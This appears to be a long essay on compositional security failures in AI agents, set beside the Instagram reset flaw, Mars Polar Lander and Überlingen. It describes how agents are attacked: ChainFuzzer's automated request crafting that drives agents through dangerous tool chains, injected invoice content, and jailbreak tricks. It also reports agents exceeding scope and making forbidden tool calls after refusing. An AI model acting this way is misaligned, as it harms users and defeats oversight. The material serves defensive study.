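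Capabilities solve less of the problem when a program works through many steps. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) points out that such a program may hold several unrelated authorities and use one that the original request didn't include. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent forwards that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment system accepts the finance agent's valid credentials. A capability limited to reading the mailbox wouldn't prevent this if the finance agent could already make payments.

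The same paper identifies three ways an AI agent differs from Hardy's compiler. Its decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Authority passes through a chain of people, programs and other agents. The hostile request arrives inside something the agent reads, such as an email, whereas Hardy's user gave the compiler an explicit instruction.

Common software for building agents leaves it to developers to prevent this. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent can call, but none reliably blocks a call whose recipient or amount is unauthorised. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account. Developers can add the missing check, so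 products built with these frameworks aren't necessarily vulnerable.

### Checking states instead of sequences

A developer can sometimes prove that an agent's tools will never break a particular rule. For the Instagram flaw, the rule is that a reset link goes only to an address that belonged to the account before the session began. This rule should be an *invariant*, a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. The model below has five invented tools, because Meta hasn't published its real ones. Only the missing address comparison comes from Meta's account of the flaw.

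| Tool | When it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an address on file | Before a link is sent | Stores the address and clears any earlier match |
| Enter another address | Before a link is sent | Stores the address and clears any earlier match |
| Compare | After an address is entered | Records a match if the address is on file |
| Send reset link | With the flaw: after an address is entered. Repaired: only after a match | Sends the link to the stored address |
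| Set new password | After a link is sent | Changes the password |

With five tools, the number of possible sequences of one to six tool calls is

5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ + 5⁵ + 5⁶ = 19,530.

Allowing up to ten calls raises the number of possible sequences to more than 12 million, and a real conversation has no fixed limit on calls. But only five yes-or-no facts matter for the rule: whether the session has an address, whether that address was on file beforehand, whether the system has recorded a match, whether it has sent a link, and whether the password has changed. These facts can combine in at most 2⁵ = 32 ways, however long the conversation lasts.

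To check the rule, a program starts from the state in which all five facts are false. It tries every tool there, records any new states, and does the same from each of them until no new states appear. This takes at most 32 × 5 = 160 trials. The table lists every state the program finds, and the states in the last two rows break the rule.

| Address entered | On file before the session | Match recorded | Link sent | Password changed | Reachable with the flaw | Reachable after the repair |
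|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
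| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

With the flaw, two calls are enough to break the rule: enter another address, then send the link. A tester trying short sequences would have found this quickly. The advantage of checking states comes after the repair, when the search shows that no sequence of any length breaks the rule. In every reachable state,

link sent ⇒ match recorded ⇒ address on file before the session.

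The repair can still fail if the programmer restores the comparison but forgets to clear the old match when someone enters a new address. An attacker who knows the owner's address could enter it, have the system compare it, then enter their own address and request the link. The comparison would be correct for the first address, but the system would use the result for the second. The state search finds this mistake too.

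The search tries every tool in every state, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. Engineers call this method *model checking*. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes similar models of AI agents, in which the states include facts such as "authenticated" and the language model can make any available choice.

### Limits of the model

The proof covers only the tools in the model. If the real assistant could also add an email address to an account, as reporters said Meta's did, a comparison with the current list would no longer rule out the bad state.

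The model also reduces an unlimited number of email addresses to two kinds, on file and not on file. This works only if the programs agree on which addresses are the same. The chatbots that De Ceukelaire tested treated different spellings of one address as separate addresses. The opposite mistake would be worse here, because if the comparison treated two spellings as equal but the mail system delivered them to different people, the link could go to a stranger even though the model showed a match.

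Other systems can change the facts while the agent is working. An owner might remove an old address through the Instagram app after the assistant has recorded a match but before it sends the link. The link would then go to a mailbox the owner no longer trusts. This would still satisfy the rule, because the address was on file when the session began, so the designer would need a stricter one. An attacker who added an address in an earlier session would also satisfy the original rule.

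Larger models quickly become difficult to search, because each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Fifty facts allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. A designer can keep the model small by leaving out facts that don't affect the rule, but if they leave out one that does, the proof may not hold for the real system.

A tool that runs arbitrary code is the hardest to model. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous means predicting whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. A list of approved tools doesn't solve this if it includes an interpreter, because the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data. If memory and running time are limited, the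 problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete.

Franco and Gershenson rule out only a method that works for every agent, which is less than their title suggests. The 1976 theorem is similarly limited for access systems. The five-tool assistant can't run arbitrary code, and 30 trials are enough to check its repaired version. Franco and Gershenson's result is a good reason not to give a recovery assistant an interpreter, which would let it run such code.

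### Testing real agents with ChainFuzzer

Many developers have no model of their agent's states, so they have to test for dangerous combinations. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) built a program that automates this testing and tried it on 20 popular open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools. The applications used GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

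ChainFuzzer first looks for tools that can do serious damage with the data they receive, for example by running a command or querying a database. It then works backwards to find other tools that could supply that data, either directly or through a saved file or database record. Next, it writes a request that gets the agent to use the tools in that order, revising the request when the agent does something else. Finally, it supplies harmful test data and checks whether the last tool acts on it.

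The researchers found 199 potentially dangerous tools and 2,388 candidate chains. For 2,213 of the chains, they produced a request that worked five times in a row. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) required more than one tool. When they turned off the part of ChainFuzzer that finds chains, it found only 63 vulnerabilities, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of them.

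These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in normal use, because ChainFuzzer keeps adjusting its requests until the agent follows the chosen chain. In a sample of 200 chains, the first version of the request succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 95% after revision. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 225 began with harmful input from the user. That is a serious problem for an online service with many customers, but less so for a program that people run on their own computers, because they could usually run the same command themselves. The other 140 began with outside content, such as a web page, and could affect a user who had done nothing wrong.

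Many of these vulnerabilities probably aren't compositional failures in the strict sense. A tool that executes any command it receives is arguably unsafe by itself, even if an attacker needs other tools to reach it. But a specification might allow such a tool on the assumption that its input comes from a trusted source, and the chain of tools then breaks that assumption.

The language model's refusals were not a reliable safeguard. In 500 trials on vulnerabilities the researchers had already confirmed, the original test data caused the harmful effect 18% of the time, and altered versions did so 89% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding checks to the tools themselves, such as accepting only approved web addresses, and tracking where data came from as it passes between tools. ChainFuzzer can't show that an application is safe, because it may miss chains or fail to make the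 agent follow them. The one application in which it found nothing could still have vulnerabilities.

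## What do accidents teach about parts that each did their job?

Safety engineers have long had to look for dangerous combinations in systems too large to model completely. Accident reports are also a better source than most accounts of break-ins, because official investigators publish the designs, tests and recordings that companies usually keep private.

### Reliability and safety

A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids causing harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that people confuse the two, and in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) she applies the distinction to security. The reset links in the Instagram takeovers were reliable but not safe. A service that crashes before sending any link is unreliable, but a thief can't use it to get into an account.

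*STPA Primer*, a guide to one of Leveson's methods, distinguishes between accidents in which a part fails and component interaction accidents, which can result from design flaws or unsafe interactions between parts. A compositional failure is the security version of a component interaction accident.

In slides for a conference talk, Leveson lists three assumptions that must hold for testing each part separately to work: parts behave the same alone as they do in the whole, feedback loops don't affect them, and engineers can examine interactions two at a time. Leveson argues that these assumptions no longer hold for tightly connected systems that depend on software. McCullough's two boxes are a small example of the feedback problem, since they leaked secrets only when each could send messages to the other.

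### Mars Polar Lander

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the Mars Polar Lander mission for NASA, lost contact with the lander when it reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and never regained it. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to software that shut off the descent engines too early. The review board had little doubt about this, but it couldn't rule out other causes because the lander sent no data during its descent.

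Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In tests, this movement produced false signals that typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. If the timing is random, a signal of d milliseconds, where d is between 10 and 20, has a (d − 10)/10 chance of covering two readings. A 16-millisecond signal would therefore register as a touchdown 60% of the time.

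The probable sequence was:

1. A leg unfolded, and the software stored a touchdown for that leg.
2. The false signal ended, but the stored value stayed.
3. At 40 metres, the software tested the sensor. It now correctly showed no contact, so the software marked it as healthy.
4. The software combined the healthy sensor with the stored touchdown and shut off the engines.

The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

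√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second, or about 50 miles per hour.

The system requirements should have prevented this, because they stated that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height that engineers later changed to 40. Engineers left this requirement out of the software's own specification, although they carried over the neighbouring ones. Even the original requirement didn't mention false signals from the legs, so a programmer who read it might not have known its purpose. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which reviewed the losses for NASA, also found that no software requirement covered clearing false signals. For the next lander, engineers fixed the problem with one line of code that reset the stored value before each new check.

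The software met its own specification and the sensors behaved as they normally did, so this was a compositional failure in the strict sense. But someone who compared the software with the system requirements would have called it faulty. Meta said its recovery tool worked as intended, but whether that tool was faulty also depends on which document is used to define what was intended. The software's error resembles the stale address match in the earlier model of a recovery tool.

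Engineers came close to finding the problem several times. A leg test on June 16, 1997 recorded the false signals, but reviewers didn't consider them when they examined the touchdown code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the review. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' response. After correcting the wiring, they tested the sensors successfully by pushing up on the footpads, but they didn't unfold the legs again. Another test used a sensor that was permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it.

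Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. No one found the error until after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down anyway.

Having three sensors reduced the risk of missing a real touchdown, but it also made a false detection more likely, because any one sensor could stop the engines. If each leg had an independent 50% chance of falsely registering a touchdown, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Extra recovery routes create a similar problem for an account.

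### Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots how to avoid them. The TCAS computers on two planes coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both flights.

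BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last two minutes from recordings.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm in Karlsruhe, a neighbouring control centre, warns of the conflict |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
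| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both planes descended. The investigators found no sign of a TCAS malfunction in either aircraft. TCAS could guarantee separation only if both crews obeyed it, and the Tupolev's pilots had good reason to obey the controller, whose instructions are normally binding. The controller didn't know TCAS had issued instructions, because TCAS sent nothing to the ground and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report.

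TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew goes the wrong way, but only under certain conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. Those conditions never arose as the two planes descended together.

#### Which instruction should win?

TCAS was designed as a last line of defence, so its instructions should have taken priority, but the documents available to pilots did not consistently state this.

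| Document | Guidance to pilots |
|---|---|
| ICAO's technical standards | Avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction |
| ICAO's operating procedures | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose what to do |
| The manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow its instructions |
| The Tupolev's flight manual | Looking out and obeying air traffic control matter most, and TCAS is an additional aid |
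| Guidance from European regulators | Follow TCAS if the two conflict (not binding on either airline) |

The Tupolev operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, so the crew's documents contradicted each other. A copilot with no assigned role on the flight twice called out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The first time, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's instruction came only seven seconds before the TCAS instruction, and BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

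*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes the same conflict in an earlier near-collision over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS.

#### Other failures that night

Überlingen is a less clear example than the Mars lander because several parts did fail. Two controllers were on night duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, which management had tolerated for years. The other had to work at two stations with different radio frequencies and was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching another airport.

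Technicians were also working on the radar system that night. The controller didn't know that their work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. The work also cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. A fault in the backup telephone kept him from reaching the airport where the Airbus was due to land, and he lost time trying. The Karlsruhe controllers called him eleven times but couldn't reach him. An audible alarm went off in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

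The controller would have had to give his first instruction a minute earlier to keep the planes the required distance apart. If he had, TCAS would not have needed to intervene. The BFU therefore names both his late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS as immediate causes. It names the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich as the wider conditions behind the accident. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

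A clear precedence rule would probably have prevented the collision even after all these failures. Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. In 2004 it recommended work on sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, so they would know when the system had intervened.

Both recommendations apply to an AI agent working among fixed controls. Like the controller, the agent chooses its next step from incomplete information. If a fraud check blocks a password reset that the agent has approved, the designer needs to have decided which decision takes precedence, and the agent needs to receive the result. Software has an advantage over TCAS because a recovery program can refuse to carry out the agent's tool call, while TCAS could only advise the pilots.

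### STAMP and STPA

Investigators using traditional accident models look for a first failure that triggered others. With Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), they instead ask why nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits. In STAMP, a controller is any person or program that gives commands. It uses feedback about the thing it controls to maintain a *process model*, its picture of the current situation. Many accidents happen because that picture is wrong.

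*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the Mars lander as an example. Vibration of the legs produced false feedback, so the software's process model indicated that the lander was on the ground, and the software gave a command that would have been right if it had been. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned his attention back to the Airbus. He didn't know that the Boeing was also descending.

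System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses the same ideas to look for possible accidents before they happen. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps, which a generic account recovery service with an AI agent can illustrate.

**1. The analyst defines losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome the analyst wants to prevent, such as a stranger taking over an account or the owner losing it permanently. The Finnish research institute VTT defines a hazard as a state that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. One hazard here is that a stranger holds a working reset link. Another is that the owner has no way left to prove ownership. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "no stranger may hold a working reset link".

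**2. Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The company's managers set the recovery rules and should receive fraud reports. The agent talks to the person asking for help and makes tool calls to a recovery program, which changes the account and returns the results. The account owner receives notices and can report a theft. The diagram can reveal missing feedback, such as a theft report that never reaches the agent.

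**3. Find unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks how it could cause a hazard in four different ways.

| How the command is unsafe | Sending a reset link | Locking an account |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The owner proves ownership but gets no link | A thief has the account and the service doesn't lock it |
| Given when harmful | The link goes to an address the owner never registered | A stranger's false report locks the owner out |
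| Wrong time or order | The link goes out before the address check finishes | The lock comes after the thief has read the messages |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The link still works after the owner reports a theft | The lock ends before the owner has set a new password |

**4. The analyst explains how each could happen.** For example, the link might go to an address the owner never registered because the recovery program accepts any address or still holds a match for an earlier address. The agent might treat a familiar location as proof of identity. Two teams might each expect the other's program to compare the addresses. The analyst then turns each explanation into a requirement for a particular part or team. Doing this could have supplied the sentence missing from the lander's software specification.

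The example benefits from hindsight, because the Instagram takeovers had already revealed the most important hazard. STPA can't prove that the list is complete, though it covers more than the earlier state search, which checked where reset links went but not whether owners could get back into their accounts.

#### The security version

Young and Leveson (2013) propose in *Systems thinking for safety and security* that security analysts concentrate less on attackers and more on the system structure that lets a vulnerable state arise. STPA-Sec, their security version of the method, keeps the same steps but adds deliberate actions to the explanations considered in the last step. In the Instagram case, an analyst who started with the attackers might have tried to stop them from faking a location, while one who started with the hazard of a stranger holding a reset link would have had to ask how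 the service chose the link's destination.

### STPA applied to AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an imaginary calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and all three tools work correctly.

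The researchers began with what each person expects from the agent. The user expects privacy and the colleagues expect prompt notice of changes, so the possible losses are a leak and a delay. To prevent these, the researchers wrote two rules that a program can check. An email must leave out anything private to the user unless the recipient was invited to that event, and the agent must email every attendee after each change. A separate program would check each tool call before it ran, and could block it, allow it or ask the user to confirm.

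Doshi and colleagues then built a mathematical model of the design in Alloy, a tool that searches all sequences of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is evidence that the rules work together in the model, but the team had not yet built a program to enforce them on a real agent. The result also depends on correct labels, because the rules would not stop a medical appointment from leaking if the calendar marked it as public.

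*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool in which a language model helps engineers perform safety analyses. The analysis covered the model, the programs that check its output and the engineer on call, and it identified hazards such as a model call that nobody logs, a report that goes out by email despite unresolved errors, and a falsified system description that steers the tool's analysis. Each hazard led to a new constraint. This shows that STPA can produce specific requirements for this kind of software, but nobody can tell from a list of hazards how many others the analysts missed.

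*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) addresses the broader problem of people losing control of AI systems. It points out that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly, because surrounding conditions can make an otherwise correct command unsafe.

### Perrow's normal accidents

STPA assumes that better design can prevent most interaction accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow was less optimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will inevitably have such accidents. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or immediately understand. They are also tightly coupled, which means one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow called these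 accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they happen often. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

The Überlingen collision gives this view some support, since TCAS was an added safety device that created a new way for instructions to conflict. But that doesn't mean aviation would be safer without TCAS, which can still separate two planes after a controller makes a mistake.

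Perrow's critics included a Berkeley group around Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, and found organisations that ran hazardous operations with remarkably few serious accidents. They credited training, backup staff and a habit of reporting mistakes. Perrow's supporters could reply that a good record doesn't show an accident is impossible. Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, objected that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, and that ordinary management failures explained even Three Mile Island. Leveson and several colleagues wrote in 2009 that Perrow was too pessimistic and the Berkeley group too optimistic, and that both confused reliability with safety.

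The two investigations here support Leveson's view, because each identified a missing or unclear rule that someone could have written beforehand. Such rules are much easier to identify after an accident, though, and the Mars engineers missed theirs in several reviews and tests. Perrow's idea of coupling is still useful to designers. An assistant that can reset a password within one short conversation leaves the owner almost no time to object, and a company can give the owner more time without first predicting every interaction.

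### Accidents have no attacker

The lander's legs happened to produce a signal of the right length, and the two planes happened to descend together. An attacker doesn't need that kind of coincidence, because they can look for the dangerous combination deliberately and then repeat it.

Suppose a recovery service has a flaw that honest users trigger by accident once in a million requests. At 10,000 requests a day, that would happen about once every 100 days, and the company might reasonably treat it as a minor problem. But an attacker who discovered the trigger could use it on every request, so the accident rate would be almost useless for estimating the risk.

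Attackers can also share what they find, as they did with the Instagram method on Telegram. In *Security informed safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield describe increasingly sophisticated attackers and the spread of ready-made attacks as major challenges for safety engineering.

Accident reports are therefore useful for understanding how assumptions between parts get lost, but much less useful for estimating how often this will cause harm once someone is looking for the gap. The Mars testers checked a sensor that was permanently on but not one that was on briefly. That approach would be even riskier in security, because an attacker can keep trying the cases the testers left out.

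## What does an AI agent change, compared with a help desk or a fixed script?

Attackers exploited gaps between account recovery procedures long before AI agents were involved. In August 2012, hackers who wanted journalist Mat Honan's three-character Twitter username broke into his Amazon, Apple, Google and Twitter accounts in turn. They reset his Twitter password 29 minutes after calling Apple's support line, and they also erased his phone, tablet and laptop.

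*How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (Honan, 2012) traces the takeover to the last four digits of a credit card number. Amazon displayed these digits inside a customer's account to help the customer tell cards apart. Apple's telephone support accepted the same digits, together with a billing address, as proof of identity. Each practice was safe only without the other, because Apple's check relied on the digits being secret and Amazon displayed them.

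Amazon's support staff had also let the hackers into Honan's account after they gave details that were easy to find, so Amazon's procedure was itself weak. Accounts differ on whether Apple's staff followed Apple's procedure. An Apple spokesperson said the company's policies "were not followed completely". But Apple's support staff twice told Honan that the details the hackers gave Apple were all they needed, and his magazine, *Wired*, got the same result with another account three days after the attack. The worker who took the hackers' call was therefore probably doing what Apple's staff normally did. If so, the takeover was close to a compositional failure in the strict sense, between two companies that had little reason to compare their procedures.

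The other precedent is a lawsuit that Clorox, which makes cleaning products, filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. The complaint, summarised in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, alleges that on August 11, 2023, an intruder posing as an employee phoned the help desk several times, and that staff reset the employee's passwords and second factor and changed the phone number that received the codes. The intruder allegedly used later calls to get into the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security. Clorox says the staff never verified the caller's identity or sent the emails that should have alerted the first employee and that employee's manager.

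Clorox is asking for $380 million. Its complaint includes three partial transcripts of calls, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit go ahead. The ruling doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

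If Clorox is right, the help desk broke its own rules, so this was not a compositional failure. The case is still a useful comparison because the help desk could change the password, the second factor and the phone number on one caller's word. Instagram's recovery tool couldn't change the second factor, which is why that factor kept strangers out. The help desk's rules were also weak in places. When the company's verification tool was unavailable, staff were supposed to ask for the employee's username and manager's name, which an outsider could probably find out.

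### Five points of comparison

The table compares a help-desk worker, a fixed script and an AI agent doing the same account recovery work.

| | Help-desk worker | Fixed script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the order of steps? | The worker, guided by a written procedure | A programmer, in advance | The model, within the limits of its tools |
| What can text influence? | Whatever a caller can talk the worker into | Only the fields the program reads | Any decision the model makes, even through text hidden from the user |
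| What does another try cost an attacker? | Several minutes on the phone | Almost nothing, but the same input normally gives the same result | Almost nothing, and the same input may give a different result |
| Do all copies fail alike? | Partly, because workers share training but differ as people | Yes | Mostly, with some randomness |
| Can suspicion stop the process? | Yes, if the worker acts on it | Only for warning signs a programmer listed | Sometimes, but an agent can refuse in words and still act |

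An AI agent has some of the weaknesses of both a help desk worker and a fixed script. Like a worker, it accepts requests in ordinary language and can depart from the usual order of steps. Like a script, it can serve thousands of people at once, so an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. The people who called Apple and the Clorox help desk, by contrast, had to persuade one worker at a time.

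### Cheap retries

Even a rare mistake becomes likely after enough tries. If an agent wrongly grants 0.1% of fraudulent requests and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 10,000 tries can expect about ten successes and has a 99.995% chance of at least one. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 693 tries. A help desk with the same error rate would be much safer because calls take longer. At ten minutes each, 10,000 consecutive calls would take 69 days without a break, and somebody would probably notice. An attacker who could hold 100 one-minute conversations with an agent at the same time would finish in under two hours.

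Limiting the number of tries per account isn't enough to stop an attacker who doesn't care whose account they get into. With a limit of five, the risk to any particular owner is about 0.5%, but an attacker who spreads 10,000 tries over 2,000 accounts can expect about ten successes. The service would also need to detect the pattern across accounts.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the effect depends on why they fail. If only one account in a thousand is vulnerable, no number of attempts will open the others, but if one wording in a thousand always works, the attacker only has to find it once. The Instagram attackers apparently didn't need luck, because the missing address check let the same simple request work repeatedly.

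### Do two checks fail together?

A company might try to reduce the error rate by adding a second check, such as another AI agent that reviews the first one's decisions. As with a password and a second factor, the benefit depends on whether the two fail independently. When each check misses 1% of fraudulent requests, 0.01% get past both if the failures are independent, but 1% do if the checks always miss the same requests.

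Engineers had proposed making software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and deciding each answer by a vote among the versions. This works best if different people make different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether human programmers' mistakes are independent.

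Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 joint failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

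About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, several students wrote a check for whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Each of the shared faults examined first involved programs from both universities, so the students had not copied each other. They probably made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

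Supporters of the voting method disputed the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. They had tested one small program and concluded only that voting could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometry error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size, they calculated the circle that passes through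 all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs written by different companies' models in different languages failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of individual failures, and voting is good at removing an error that only one program makes. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, because at least two of their members made the same mistake. That may be a good result when inputs are random, but an attacker would look for those 419 cases.

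Code written by agents is only indirect evidence about the decisions agents make while running. Forecasting studies come somewhat closer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that run the same model. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. For ten agents it gives

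10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

Ten such agents trading in a simulated prediction market were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The models probably reason less alike than those correlations suggest, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked separately.

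For security checks, the most relevant figures come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which studies models that judge whether claims are true. The correlation between two models' errors was only 0.25, but both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. If p is the share that each check misses and ρ is the correlation, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 1% and ρ = 0.25, this gives

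0.01² + 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0026, or 0.26%.

The second check would then catch about three quarters of what the first one missed, but the remaining risk would be 26 times the estimate that assumes the two checks fail independently.

### Agents that refuse and act anyway

A help-desk worker who refuses a caller's request normally doesn't then carry it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether AI agents are equally consistent. In February 2026, they gave six models simulated tools for work in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. For each field, they wrote two legitimate requests and seven requests for information the agent should not access. Of those seven, five used known tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, and two were direct requests.

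The researchers also varied the operator's instructions to the agent. One version was neutral, another told the agent to verify that each action was authorised, and a third encouraged it to use its tools freely. A separate program blocked forbidden tool calls in some runs, only recorded them in others, and was absent from the rest. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs. Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden, so the main result didn't depend on another model to classify the calls.

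The table gives the percentage of improper requests on which each agent attempted no forbidden tool call.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to verify authorisation | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

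A few sentences from the operator changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 percentage points. A company that tests an agent and later rewrites its instructions can't assume the old result still holds.

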